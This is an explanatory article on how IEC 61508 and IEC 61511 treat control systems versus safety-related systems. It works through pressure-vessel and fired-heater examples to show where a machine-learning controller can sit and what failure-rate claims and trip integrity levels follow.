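# Placing machine learning in the control system rather than the safety-related system under IEC 61508

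## How IEC 61508 separates control from safety

IEC 61508 is the generic international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly when a machine or plant fails. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes it in seven parts, and anyone who claims compliance must follow the first four. Manufacturers certify products against it, and committees have based sector standards on it, such as IEC 61511 for the process industry. The standard distinguishes the system that runs the equipment from the systems that prevent harm, and most of its requirements apply to the latter. Engineers can therefore use machine learning in a hazardous plant without certifying it if they put the learned software in the control system and leave protection to conventional technology.

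Separate protective systems predate IEC 61508. Until the 1980s engineers built them from electromechanical relays, and when programmable controllers arrived, many people doubted that software belonged in them. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026), lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, lists the objections: relay logic was easier to understand and verify, software faults could stay hidden for long periods until particular conditions triggered them, and a program was easier to alter than wiring. According to *An introduction to Functional Safety and IEC 61508* (2002), an application note from the equipment maker MTL Instruments Group, the standard's drafters in 1995 wanted engineers to specify safety requirements separately from the plant's ordinary functions, so that they could implement those requirements as simply as possible and validate them separately.

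The IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 between 1998 and 2000 and the second, which is still current, in 2010. Voting on the third edition of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### A pressure vessel and its trip

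Suppose a heater warms a liquid in a closed steel vessel. A controller reads a pressure sensor and adjusts the heater to hold the pressure at the value the operator has chosen. A second pressure sensor feeds a separate logic unit, which cuts the power to the heater and opens a vent valve if the pressure climbs well above its normal range. Engineers call this second arrangement a trip.

The vessel and its heater are the equipment under control (EUC), the standard's term for the machine, plant or vehicle whose hazards engineers are assessing. The controller, its sensor and the device that regulates the heater make up the control system. It uses signals from the equipment and the operator to make the equipment operate as desired.

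A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, for one specific hazardous event. Here the event is the vessel bursting from overpressure, and the function is to cut the heat and open the vent at a set pressure. If the vessel could also run dry and overheat, that event would need its own safety function. A safe state is a condition in which the risk is tolerable. This vessel is easy to put in a safe state by turning the heater off and releasing the pressure, but other equipment can be harder to make safe. In guidance to the chemical industry, the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) separates passive actions, such as removing power, from active ones, such as emergency cooling. HSE's *Control systems* notes that active measures depend heavily on power and other utilities, which can also fail.

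The trip is a safety-related system, meaning a designated system that carries out safety functions and that engineers rely on for a stated amount of risk reduction. It includes everything the function needs. In a similar example from Lundteigen, software must trip a reactor on high pressure. The system there consists, in order, of a pressure transmitter, a safety input module, shutdown logic in a dedicated controller, an output module and a valve. HSE would also include the power and air supplies wherever the function depends on them.

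That definition covers only designated systems. The ordinary controller prevents overpressure far more often than the trip does, but it is not a safety-related system as long as nobody relies on it for the required risk reduction or claims that its dangerous failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour. Designers may build safety functions into the control system, and the standard's safety requirements then apply there. MTL's introduction describes separation as the preferred arrangement.

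A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. A drifting sensor, a jammed regulator or an operator's mistake could raise the vessel's pressure and place a demand on the trip.

### Closing the gap to tolerable risk

Engineers begin the risk assessment as if the trip did not exist. They identify the hazardous events that the equipment and its control system could produce during normal operation, faults and foreseeable misuse, and estimate the risk of each. This "EUC risk" is the baseline for the steps that follow. Fowler (2022) argues in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector* that this baseline is often overlooked in transport, where some practitioners analyse how a safety system might fail without first asking how much risk it has to remove.

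The engineers then compare the EUC risk with the tolerable risk, which is the risk society accepts in that context. IEC 61508 does not set a figure for tolerable risk, because it depends on law and policy and differs between countries. The difference between the EUC risk and the tolerable risk is the necessary risk reduction. Safety functions must provide this reduction, together with other measures such as mechanical relief valves or walls that contain a spill.

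For a trip that rarely has to act, the arithmetic is short:

frequency of the hazardous event = frequency of demands × probability that the trip fails on demand

Lundteigen gives an example that fits the vessel well. Demands arrive once a year and the trip fails on 0.005 of them, or one in 200, so the hazardous event occurs on average once in 200 years. The trip reduces the event's frequency by a factor of 200, which engineers call the risk reduction factor.

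If a better controller loses control of the pressure only once in ten years, the same trip, with its factor of 200, reduces the event to once in 2,000 years. The controller's quality therefore affects how often the event occurs, even though the controller is not a safety-related system. Wilson, of HSE, and Black, of the oil company BP, observed that control systems, with their sensors and actuators, are often the main source of demands on protection (Wilson and Black (1997), in *Emerging International Standards for Instrument Protection Systems Used in Safety Applications*). Where control failures can raise the demand rate, HSE expects designers to consider how often and in what ways they occur, and to keep the control and protection systems independent and separate.

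The formula counts a trip as successful whenever it operates, but Fowler objects that even a perfectly reliable safety function can remove only a limited amount of risk. The actual reduction is this maximum, minus what is lost when the function fails to operate and the new risk it creates when it operates wrongly. If the vent is too narrow for the fastest pressure rise the heater can cause, the vessel may burst even if every component of the trip works. If the vent opens for no reason while somebody is standing at the outlet, the trip causes the harm. A new controller can expose the first weakness by driving the vessel into conditions that the trip's designers never considered, and more reliable components would not help.

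### Safety integrity levels and the two kinds of demand

The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. Each level has a band of permitted failure, and Fowler gives the bands for both modes of operation. The risk reduction factors in the table are the reciprocals of the probabilities beside them.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
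|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

A dangerous failure is one that prevents a safety function from acting when needed. The vessel's trip, with a 0.005 probability of dangerous failure on demand, falls in the SIL 2 band. Strictly, the level applies to the function, not to a device, so a "SIL 2 controller" is one that can support functions up to SIL 2.

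A low-demand function acts only on demand and no more than once a year. A high-demand function also acts only on demand, but more than once a year. A continuous function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) reproduces these definitions from the 2010 wording. According to Omron's *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation*, the first edition also classed a function as high-demand if demands came more than twice as often as proof tests, the periodic checks for hidden faults.

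Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, an extract from the IEC's own guidance, lists burner control in furnaces, speed control in machinery and fly-by-wire control of aircraft as examples of continuous operation. In these cases a dangerous failure leads directly to a hazard unless another measure prevents it. A learned controller used this way without such a measure would be performing a safety function, even if its designers called it something else.

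The two modes need different measures because their failures are discovered differently. A trip that goes years without being needed may be broken without anyone noticing, so the relevant measure is the probability that it will fail when a demand occurs. When demands are frequent, one will soon follow almost any dangerous fault, so the measure is how often such faults arise.

A controller that often upsets the process can therefore lower the SIL band of a trip. If the vessel's trip has a single channel and technicians test it once a year, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average. A failure probability of 0.005 then implies about 0.01 dangerous faults a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The trip falls in the SIL 2 band of the low-demand column. If a new controller upsets the pressure every week, the high-demand column applies, and the same hardware drops to the SIL 1 band.

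### Random and systematic failure

The numbers in the table suit random failures better than systematic ones. Random failures come from wear and similar processes, and can occur at any point in a component's life. Engineers can estimate how often they happen and guard against them with duplicate channels, automatic diagnostics and regular proof tests. Systematic failures generally come from human error, such as an inadequate specification, and are present from the start. Software does not wear out, so all its failures are systematic, and a duplicate channel running the same program will repeat them.

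Wilson and Black describe a chemical plant where a computer controlled a batch reactor. The specification told the programmers that on any fault the computer should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. The computer also had to increase the flow of cooling water immediately after catalyst entered the reactor. A fault arose just after the catalyst had gone in. The computer held the cooling water at its old rate, the reactor overheated, and a relief valve lifted and discharged the contents into the air. No component of the computer had broken. The company had carried out a hazard analysis, but it had not worked out what would happen if the computer held every variable constant at that point in the process.

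Failure rates can't predict an error like this, so IEC 61508 relies on a disciplined development process. Engineers write down what the software must do, derive the design from that document, and check each stage against the one before. Tables in Part 3 recommend techniques for this work, graded by SIL. According to Lundteigen, the tables highly recommend a strongly typed programming language, in which the compiler can catch many errors, at every SIL. They also highly recommend systematic checking of error-prone code at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Programmers should also avoid constructs that are hard to verify, such as recursion and pointers.

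### The place of a learned controller

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation rather than from explicitly written rules, so it fits this scheme badly. No document specifies what a neural network should do for each combination of pressure, temperature and heater setting. The training data take the place of that specification, and a reviewer cannot read the trained weights line by line like a program. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists the missing specification among the obstacles to verification. It also notes that a model will be wrong where its training data omit important cases, and that a model which keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Lundteigen interprets the 2010 edition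 of IEC 61508 as not permitting AI. The edition's technique tables mention AI only for fault correction, and advise against that use from SIL 2 upwards. Even if the standard does permit AI, the evidence it requires is hard to produce, so designers have a strong reason to keep the learned controller outside the safety-related system, where the standard does not require that evidence.

The learned controller can still fail in the control system, and the equipment then depends on whatever other protection is in place. Whether this arrangement is safe depends on the answers to three questions.

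1. What catches the learned component's failures? The vessel's trip catches overpressure and nothing else. If the controller could spoil the liquid into something toxic at normal pressure, the trip would never act, and the designers would need another safety function or another kind of protection.

2. How often will it have to act? The frequency of the hazardous event rises with the frequency of demands, and beyond one demand a year the measure of the trip itself changes. A controller's average performance is little guide here, since it may save energy on most days and still lose the pressure more often than the simple controller it replaced.

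3. Can the two fail together? If the controller and the trip shared one pressure sensor and it stuck at a low reading, the controller would add heat while the trip saw nothing wrong. Engineers call this a common cause failure. Separate sensors remove that particular cause, but HSE also names shared power supplies, wiring routes, maintenance procedures and personnel, any of which can disable a controller and its trip on the same day.

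## A learned pressure controller and the 10⁻⁵ per hour limit

The less often the controller loses control of the pressure, the less reliable the vessel's trip has to be. A designer who wants a cheaper trip therefore has a reason to claim that the controller hardly ever fails. Two clauses in Part 1 of IEC 61508 (2010) restrict that claim. Clause 7.5.2.5 sets the point at which a control system becomes safety-related, and clause 7.5.2.6 sets the conditions for not designating it as safety-related.

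### The claim and its conditions

Under clause 7.5.2.5, as Fowler quotes it, engineers must treat a control system as safety-related, and apply the standard to it, if they claim that a single control function has an average frequency of dangerous failures below 10⁻⁵ per hour. A note adds that they must meet all the requirements for the SIL that corresponds to the claim. A year has 8,760 hours, so the limit is 0.088 failures a year, or one in a little over 11 years. The better controller in the previous section lost control of the pressure once in ten years, so it would just qualify as an ordinary control system. If its designers claimed one failure in twenty years, they would have to meet the requirements for SIL 1.

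The rule limits how low a failure rate engineers can claim for the controller, whatever rate it achieves. A learned controller might run for fifty years without losing control of the pressure, and engineers could still choose not to designate it as safety-related, provided they designed the trip as if the controller failed every 11 years.

The term "single function" suits conventional control systems, which often have separate loops for pressure and level. A neural network that sets the heater, feed pump and stirrer together has no such internal boundaries. The cautious approach is to count, for each hazardous event, every network output that could lead to it.

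Clause 7.5.2.6 covers a control system whose failures place demands on the protection and which the designers do not intend to designate. IEC (1997), the final draft of the first edition, has the conditions under the number 7.5.2.4. Some guides still use that number, among them Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To*. In the 2010 edition, 7.5.2.4 is a different clause. The conditions are:

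- The claimed rate of dangerous failure is no lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- Data support the claimed rate.
- Engineers have identified all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes of the control system, and have taken them into account in the safety requirements.
- The control system is separate and independent from the safety-related systems and from any other protective measures.

Under the 1997 draft, a control system that misses any of these becomes safety-related.

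The third condition can be hard to meet even with conventional equipment. In an example from IEC, an early analysis may consider what happens if a valve fails open or fails closed. When engineers later study the detailed design of the control system, they may find that the control system could also make the valve oscillate, which is another way a hazardous event could occur.

A learned controller offers little detailed design to study, because its behaviour is determined by trained weights. The vessel's controller acts only through the heater, so engineers can instead ask what the worst possible sequence of heater commands would do. Full power raises the pressure until the trip acts. Rapid switching might make the pressure swing up and down below the trip point for months and fatigue the steel, and an overpressure trip would never respond to that. The designers would have to limit how fast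 the heater can switch, or add another form of protection.

Separation matters more as the trip becomes more reliable. Suppose the controller fails once a year, and one in 1,000 of those failures has a cause that also disables the trip, such as a stuck sensor that both of them read. The vessel then bursts about once in 1,000 years from these shared causes alone, however high the trip's SIL. Part 5 of IEC 61508 includes a figure on this kind of common cause failure between the control system and the safety-related system. For one protective measure to count as independent of another, the 1997 draft requires that they use different methods and different types of equipment, share no parts or services whose failure could disable both, share no operating, maintenance or test procedures, and be physically separate. Designers who cannot meet all of these requirements may instead show by analysis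 that the probability of a dependent failure is low enough for the integrity they need. If one computer runs both the learned controller and the trip logic, designers must also demonstrate non-interference between them.

### Why the limit sits at the edge of SIL 1

The 10⁻⁵ limit comes from the table of safety integrity levels. A controller works all the time, so the relevant column is the one for high-demand and continuous functions, where SIL 1 begins just below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. According to a note in the 1997 draft, the limit exists only because a control system that is not designated as safety-related may not be credited with a failure rate that belongs to SIL 1 or better. The note contains no data on how often real control systems fail.

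Without the limit, a designer could claim 10⁻⁶ per hour for an ordinary controller, use that claim to justify a weaker trip, and skip the development work that the standard requires for that figure. The standard requires little when the claimed rate is no better than the limit. The marked-up text of IEC's 2010 edition excludes a system that can meet the tolerable risk on its own with less than SIL 1 integrity. The limit is therefore the best rate that engineers can claim without having to meet a SIL. The process industry similarly caps the credit for ordinary process control at a risk reduction factor of ten.

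The rule will probably stay in the next revision. IEC's 2025 voting draft still lists Clause 7.5.2 in its contents, and none of the significant changes that IEC (2026) lists for the third edition of Part 1 concerns the rule.

### What the trip must achieve

Suppose the tolerable frequency of a burst is 10⁻⁴ a year and the trip is the only protection. According to Fowler, the 2010 edition of the standard lets engineers specify either a tolerable rate for the hazardous event, as here, or the risk reduction they need.

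If they claim the best rate open to an undesignated controller, 10⁻⁵ per hour, the trip faces 0.088 demands a year:

required probability of failure on demand = 10⁻⁴ ÷ 0.088 ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

This is a SIL 2 requirement, close to SIL 3. If the assumed rate is one demand a year, the same division gives 10⁻⁴, at the strict end of SIL 3.

At one demand a month the trip is in high-demand mode, and the division no longer applies. The engineers instead require that the trip's own dangerous failures occur no more often than the tolerable event:

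required dangerous failure rate = 10⁻⁴ per year ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This is also a SIL 3 requirement, again near the strict end. The last column of the table converts each requirement into dangerous faults per hour for a single-channel trip tested once a year, so that the rows are comparable.

| Assumed demands on the trip | Requirement | SIL | Tolerable dangerous faults in a single-channel trip |
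|---|---|---|---|
| 0.088 a year (10⁻⁵ per hour) | Failure probability of 1.1 × 10⁻³ on demand | 2 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| 1 a year | Failure probability of 10⁻⁴ on demand | 3 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| 12 a year | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour | 3 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |

If engineers designated the controller as safety-related, developed it to SIL 1 and could justify a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the trip would face 0.0088 demands a year and need a failure probability of no more than 0.011, which is also SIL 1. This might be a sensible trade for a conventional controller, but for a learned one it brings back the specification and verification problems that the designers wanted to avoid.

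### Why the calculation changes form

For monthly demands, the low-demand formula would give a required failure probability of 10⁻⁴ ÷ 12, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁶. That is stricter than SIL 4 and lower than the standard allows anyone to claim for a single safety-related system. The result is wrong because the formula counts the same fault several times.

A hidden fault in the trip lasts until a test finds it or a demand arrives, and with yearly tests the average wait for a test is six months. If demands come once in 11 years, the chance of one falling within those six months is small and roughly proportional to the demand rate, so it makes sense to multiply the demand rate by the trip's probability of failure on demand. If demands come every month, about six would fall within the same period, and the formula would give six bursts, even though the first would destroy the vessel and expose the fault.

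One expression covers both cases. Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults in a single-channel trip, D the demand rate and T the interval between tests. Assume that demands arrive at random and that a fault is equally likely to begin at any point in the interval. The frequency of bursts is then the rate of faults multiplied by the probability that at least one demand arrives before the next test:

frequency of bursts ≈ λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) ÷ DT]

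When DT is small, the bracket is close to DT/2 and the frequency is close to D × λT/2, the demand rate multiplied by the average probability that the trip has failed. When DT is large, the bracket approaches 1 and the frequency approaches λ. With yearly tests and monthly demands, DT is 12 and the bracket is 0.92, so nearly every dangerous fault ends in a burst.

Testing the trip every three months instead of every year would cut its average failure probability to a quarter in low-demand mode. With monthly demands, more frequent testing would help much less, because a demand will usually reveal a fault before the next test does. The required failure rate also stops depending on the demand rate. It would still be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour with weekly or daily demands, since the vessel cannot burst from trip faults more often than the trip develops them. The controller would need the same failure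 rate if the vessel had no trip, so a controller that constantly loses control of the pressure leaves the whole safety requirement to the trip.

### Three hundred thousand hours

The 1997 draft requires one of three kinds of data to support the claimed rate: a record of how the control system has performed in comparable use, a reliability analysis that follows an established method, or an industry database on generic equipment. Databases and component-based analysis suit the pressure sensor, the heater regulator and the computer that runs the network, but they do not show how often a particular set of trained weights will produce the wrong heater setting. Engineers must rely mainly on operating experience for that figure.

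An annex to IEC (2000), the first edition of Part 7, gives guidance on how much experience is enough. It covers existing software, such as operating systems and compilers, that engineers want to use for safety functions. It can be used only as a benchmark for an undesignated controller, particularly because the 1997 conditions set no confidence level.

The method assumes a constant failure rate λ. The probability of seeing no failure in t hours is then e^(−λt). Engineers can reject a rate with 95% confidence if it would have produced such a clean record no more than 5% of the time:

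e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λt ≈ 3 and t ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, t is about 300,000 hours, which is 34 years for one vessel or four months for 100 of them. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the total rises to 460,000 hours. If one dangerous failure occurs, the rate can still be demonstrated with 95% confidence, but this takes about 470,000 hours. The annex's table shows 3 million hours for SIL 1 because it uses the strict end of the band, 10⁻⁶ per hour.

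Engineers generally need a record of failure-free operation three times as long as the interval they claim between failures. A claim of one failure a year requires three years of operation, and a claim of one a month requires three months. A higher claimed failure rate is therefore much easier to support than the lowest rate the standard permits.

Simulation could supply 300,000 hours of operation in days, but the annex requires the test inputs to have the same distribution as those in real operation. Part 7 also requires a simulator used for testing to respond to the software's outputs as the real plant would. Designers often train a learned controller in a simulator, and training can adapt the controller to the simulator's errors. If they then count test hours in the same simulator, those errors will not appear as failures.

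### Retraining and changed inputs

Under the annex, engineers may combine hours from several sites only if the software version is identical to the one they want to use, the inputs have a similar operating profile, and there is an effective system for reporting failures. Retraining produces new weights and therefore a new version, so on a literal reading the count of hours returns to zero.

If a controller keeps learning, each version has to gather its own operating hours. With nightly weight updates, no version gathers more than 24 hours on one vessel, and a clean record supports a claim of only 3 ÷ 24 failures per hour, or about one every eight hours. With 100 identical vessels and monthly retraining, each version gathers 73,000 hours. That supports a claim of about 0.36 failures a year, which is low enough to keep the trip in low-demand mode but four times the lowest permissible claim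 of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Reaching that limit within a month would take more than 400 vessels.

A small adjustment to a neural network's weights may not erase everything learned from the old version, but it is usually hard to limit rechecking to one part of the network. For ordinary software, Part 7 recommends an impact analysis before a modification, after which engineers may recheck only the changed module, all the affected modules or the complete system. A neural network seldom divides into modules this way. Retraining can change every weight slightly, and a small change in the weights may produce a large change in output for some combination of pressure and temperature.

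Engineers could feed the old controller's recorded inputs to the new one and compare their outputs. Close agreement would be evidence, but only for states the old controller visited. Once the new controller chooses differently, the vessel can move to a state the records don't cover. So it seems fairer to treat the old hours as support for the design and training method, and to restart the count of operating hours for the claimed rate.

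A change in the inputs can weaken the evidence from the hours already counted, even when the weights stay the same. A new supplier's liquid may boil at a lower temperature, a replacement sensor may respond more slowly, or the operator may choose a pressure outside the old range. The old hours were then accumulated under a different operating profile. Conventional controllers have the same weakness, but engineers can often calculate how a simple control law will respond to a slower sensor, while they usually have to test a network's response.

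Fowler gives the example of a quiet road, where drivers and pedestrians who avoid one another form a control system that may keep the risk tolerable by itself. This system becomes substantially less effective as traffic and pedestrian numbers rise, so Fowler advises great care with any claim about its safety. Designers of a busy crossing who relied on a failure rate from the quiet road would underestimate the risk.

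The third edition may change some of these rules. The main changes to Part 7 include a revision of this annex, with new wording, explanations and examples on software "proven in use" (IEC, 2026).

### Whether a learned controller has a constant failure rate

The calculation of 300,000 hours assumes that a failure is equally likely in every hour of operation. This assumption is often reasonable for a worn relay or a drifting sensor. But a trained network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same inputs. It fails when the vessel enters a state for which training produced a bad response.

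Such a controller can still appear to fail at random. If bad states are rare and scattered among the states the vessel visits, and the vessel moves among those states in a steady pattern, it will reach a bad one at a roughly constant average rate. This is the best argument for applying the annex to a learned controller, and engineers use much the same argument for conventional software.

The pattern of failures may not be steady, however. Suppose the network responds badly when the surrounding air is very cold. A hundred vessels on one site could run for a total of 300,000 hours without a failure between May and September, then all lose pressure on the same January night. Those hours were not independent samples of the controller's operating conditions, and more vessels on the same site would not have helped. The controller's actions also affect which states it has to handle later. A small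 error can push the vessel into an unfamiliar state, where the next error is larger, so failures may come in clusters.

Both the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 and the 2025 voting draft state that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. For a safety function, engineers may instead consider the target failure rate achieved if they have met all the requirements for a SIL. A controller not designated as safety-related has no such requirements to meet, so its claimed failure rate depends entirely on the data. For a learned controller, those data are better read as a record of performance under stated conditions than as a measurement of a fixed property.

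### Moving the burden to the trip

Critics can object that not designating an unproven controller as safety-related only moves the difficulty to the trip, and the vessel calculation supports this objection. Without evidence that the controller's dangerous failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁵ per hour, the designers must assume more frequent demands on the trip, which raises its required level from SIL 2 to SIL 3. They may then have to buy a second sensor and a second valve, and they must develop any software in the trip to stricter requirements.

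The standard openly permits this transfer. A note in the 1997 draft says that designers need not designate the control system as safety-related if the safety-related systems have adequate integrity for its normal demand rate. Omron's summary likewise describes the first condition as "allowing for" a dangerous failure rate above the SIL 1 limit. The transfer also moves the burden to equipment that engineers know how to specify, test and certify, since it is easier to prove that a pressure switch opens a vent at a set pressure than to prove that a network will never let the pressure get that high.

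A pessimistic assumption about the demand rate also protects the designers if the controller fails more often than they expect. The three trips in the table each have a single channel and yearly tests. If the controller in fact lost control of the pressure every month, the trip designed for 0.088 demands a year would allow a burst about every 480 years, 21 times the tolerable frequency. The trip designed for yearly demands would allow 1.8 times the tolerable frequency. The trip designed for monthly demands would stay within the target even if demands came every day. This third trip costs more, but the designers can rely on it without an accurate estimate of the demand rate, which nobody can measure well.

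That freedom has a limit, because the calculation covers only faults in the trip. As the previous section explained, a trip without faults may still be unable to cope with some conditions. Suppose that in one demand out of 1,000 the learned controller has heated the vessel so fast that the vent cannot release the pressure in time. Monthly demands would then cause a burst about every 83 years. The rate of these bursts rises with the demand rate, and a higher SIL does not reduce it.

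The reply to the objection therefore holds only if the trip can handle every condition that the controller can create. Designers can make this more likely by restricting the controller. A heater with a fixed maximum power limits how fast the pressure can rise, and designers can size the vent for that limit without knowing anything about the network. If the required risk reduction is still too large for one trip, they can share it between the trip and an independent mechanical relief valve. A valve that fails on no more than one demand in 100 would relax the trip's requirement, at one demand a year, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻², which is within SIL 1.

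The assumed demand rate has to remain true after the plant starts up. The 1997 draft requires engineers to record it among the assumptions of the hazard and risk analysis, to maintain that record until decommissioning, and to repeat the analysis if later decisions change its basis. For the vessel the check is simple, because the trip can log each time it acts. If the designers assumed one demand a year and the log shows three between January and June, the trip is operating in a mode they did not design it for. They have to improve the controller or the trip, or return to the old controller while they find out why.

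## A fired heater and the limit on credit for process control

In the pressure vessel calculations, the controller was only a source of demands on the trip. In refineries and chemical plants, the control system often also protects the equipment by raising an alarm or cutting back the heat when a measurement leaves its normal range. Under IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, engineers can count such a function as a protection layer, an independent measure that prevents a hazardous event or limits its consequences. They can then take at most a small credit for it and specify a less reliable safety function, even though nobody has developed the control system to the standard's safety requirements.

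IEC 61511 calls the control system the basic process control system (BPCS). Engineers usually apply the credit through layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which follows one cause to one consequence:

frequency of the hazardous event = frequency of the cause × failure probability of each protection layer in turn

Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom were among the originators of LOPA, review its misuse in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*. They describe a LOPA result as an order-of-magnitude estimate and say that engineers cannot use the method at all if the layers are not independent.

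### The limits in the 2003 and 2016 editions

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 required the risk reduction factor of an ordinary BPCS layer to be below 10. Engineers who claimed more than 10 had to design the BPCS to the standard. A claim of exactly 10, the figure most companies used, did not meet the first requirement or trigger the second. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists published failure probabilities between 0.1 and 0.01 for a BPCS layer, and its LOPA textbook adopts 0.1, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 10.

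The 2016 edition removed the mismatch. Clause 9.3.2 limits the claimed risk reduction to 10 or less, as Ed Marszal of the consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the US version of the standard since 1994, explains in a 2025 podcast. Like the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour on claimed control failures, this limit is at the boundary of SIL 1. For a higher claim, engineers must now manage as well as design the BPCS to the standard, according to Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017).

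Clause 9.3.4 limits the number of BPCS layers that engineers may credit against one sequence of events:

- If a BPCS failure started the sequence, they may credit one.
- If something else started it, they may credit two.

Clause 9.3.5 requires each of these layers to be independent enough of the initiating failure and of any other BPCS layer to support the claimed risk reduction. Its notes mention processors, input and output modules, field devices, networks, programming tools and bypasses as things to examine. They also rule out treating a hot backup controller, a spare that takes over when the main controller detects its own fault, as independent of the main controller. The two share parts such as the backplane and firmware, and the spare does not take over if the fault goes undetected.

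Kenexis justifies the limit of two with fault tree analysis, a method that calculates how shared parts affect the whole. Suppose that each layer fails on one demand in ten, and that a shared processor accounts for 0.002 of that probability. If c is the failure probability of the processor, p that of each layer's own parts and n the number of layers, then:

combined failure probability = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

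Here p is 0.098. Two layers together fail on 0.0116 of demands, so they reduce risk by a factor of 86, which is close enough to 100 for an order-of-magnitude method. Three layers reduce it by a factor of only 340, far from 1,000, because most of the remaining failures come from the processor. Angela Summers, a safety engineer quoted in Control Global's *Latest IEC 61511 second edition updates* (2018), also gives 100 as the total for two layers.

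Practitioners disagree about what the two may share. Kenexis would allow them to share only a processor, while Bridges and colleagues require separate processor cards and would allow only a common backplane. The stricter rule seems safer for learned functions, as the heater example shows.

The 2026 issue of the series does not change any of this, since Part 1 is still the 2016 text with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). To explain why the 2016 edition tightened the requirements, IEC's *Explanation and rationale for changes in IEC 61511-1* (2020) points to a growing tendency to share automation systems across several safety functions.

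### Low flow in a fired heater

A fired heater burns gas in a firebox to heat a liquid that flows through metal tubes. The liquid carries the heat away, so if the flow drops, the tubes overheat and may burst. If the liquid is water, a burst might only damage the heater, but in a hydrocracker, a refinery unit that treats oil with hydrogen at over 1,000 pounds per square inch, it could kill people.

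In the Kenexis example, the BPCS has three roles. It runs the flow loop, in which a controller reads a flow transmitter and adjusts the flow of liquid. It raises an alarm if the tubes get too hot, so an operator can act. It can also cut the burner to minimum fire, a flame too small to damage the tubes. A separate safety function shuts off the fuel completely when the flow is low.

Companies like minimum fire because a full shutdown is expensive. Operators have to purge the firebox and relight the burners in sequence, and meanwhile the product may go off specification or a distillation column may need restarting. Tubes can often survive without flow for many minutes and sometimes for hours, so some companies try minimum fire first and delay the shutdown.

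Suppose that the flow loop fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, which is the 10⁻⁵ per hour limit rounded up, and that the tolerable frequency of a burst is 10⁻⁵ a year. If the shutdown function is the only protection:

required failure probability = 10⁻⁵ ÷ 0.1 = 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3

With a credit of 10 for minimum fire, only one flow failure in ten reaches the shutdown function:

required failure probability = 10⁻⁵ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻³, which is SIL 2

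Under the 2003 edition, the sensors and valves of a SIL 3 function generally had to keep working with two hardware faults, and those of a SIL 2 function with one. By lowering the requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 2, the credit could therefore save a sensor and a valve. But both results lie exactly on the edge of a band, and a literal reading of the 2003 wording would have ruled out the saving, because a factor of 9.9 gives a required failure probability of 9.9 × 10⁻⁴, which is still SIL 3.

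The flow loop belongs to the BPCS, so engineers may credit minimum fire or the operator's response to the alarm, but not both. Kenexis doubts that minimum fire would usually qualify, because it tends to use the same flow transmitter as the loop. If a wrong reading from that transmitter caused the low flow, minimum fire would receive the same reading. The calculation above therefore assumes that minimum fire has its own transmitter and its own input and output cards.

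If a pump fails instead, and the BPCS does not control the pump, engineers may credit both layers. With 0.1 pump failures a year, the shutdown function would need a failure probability of only 10⁻², which is SIL 1, but it still has to meet the stricter requirement from the flow loop. If the company applies its tolerable frequency to both causes together, 0.011 demands a year reach the shutdown function. The requirement then becomes 9.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is back in SIL 3, so it is unwise to design a function at the very edge of a band.

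### A learned controller in the flow loop

If a learned controller runs the flow loop, its failures count as BPCS failures, so the limit of one credited layer stays the same. The failure frequency of 0.1 a year is harder to defend, because by the rule of thumb used for the pressure vessel, claiming one failure in ten years requires about 30 years of failure-free operation. If the records support only one failure a year, the shutdown function needs a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ even with credit for minimum fire, because that credit only offsets the higher failure frequency.

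A conventional minimum-fire function can still be credited as long as the network cannot defeat it. This is easy to ensure if the network controls only the liquid flow. If it also sets the burner valve, one bad output could reduce the flow and increase the fire at the same time. The minimum-fire command must then override the network's command downstream of the network, and the designers should test this with the network's output set to full fire.

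A company can credit the operator's alarm instead of minimum fire, provided that the alarm has its own temperature sensor and the operator has time to respond. Bridges and colleagues say that a company must validate and document any human response it credits, and report that most of the companies they work with have no programme for testing these responses.

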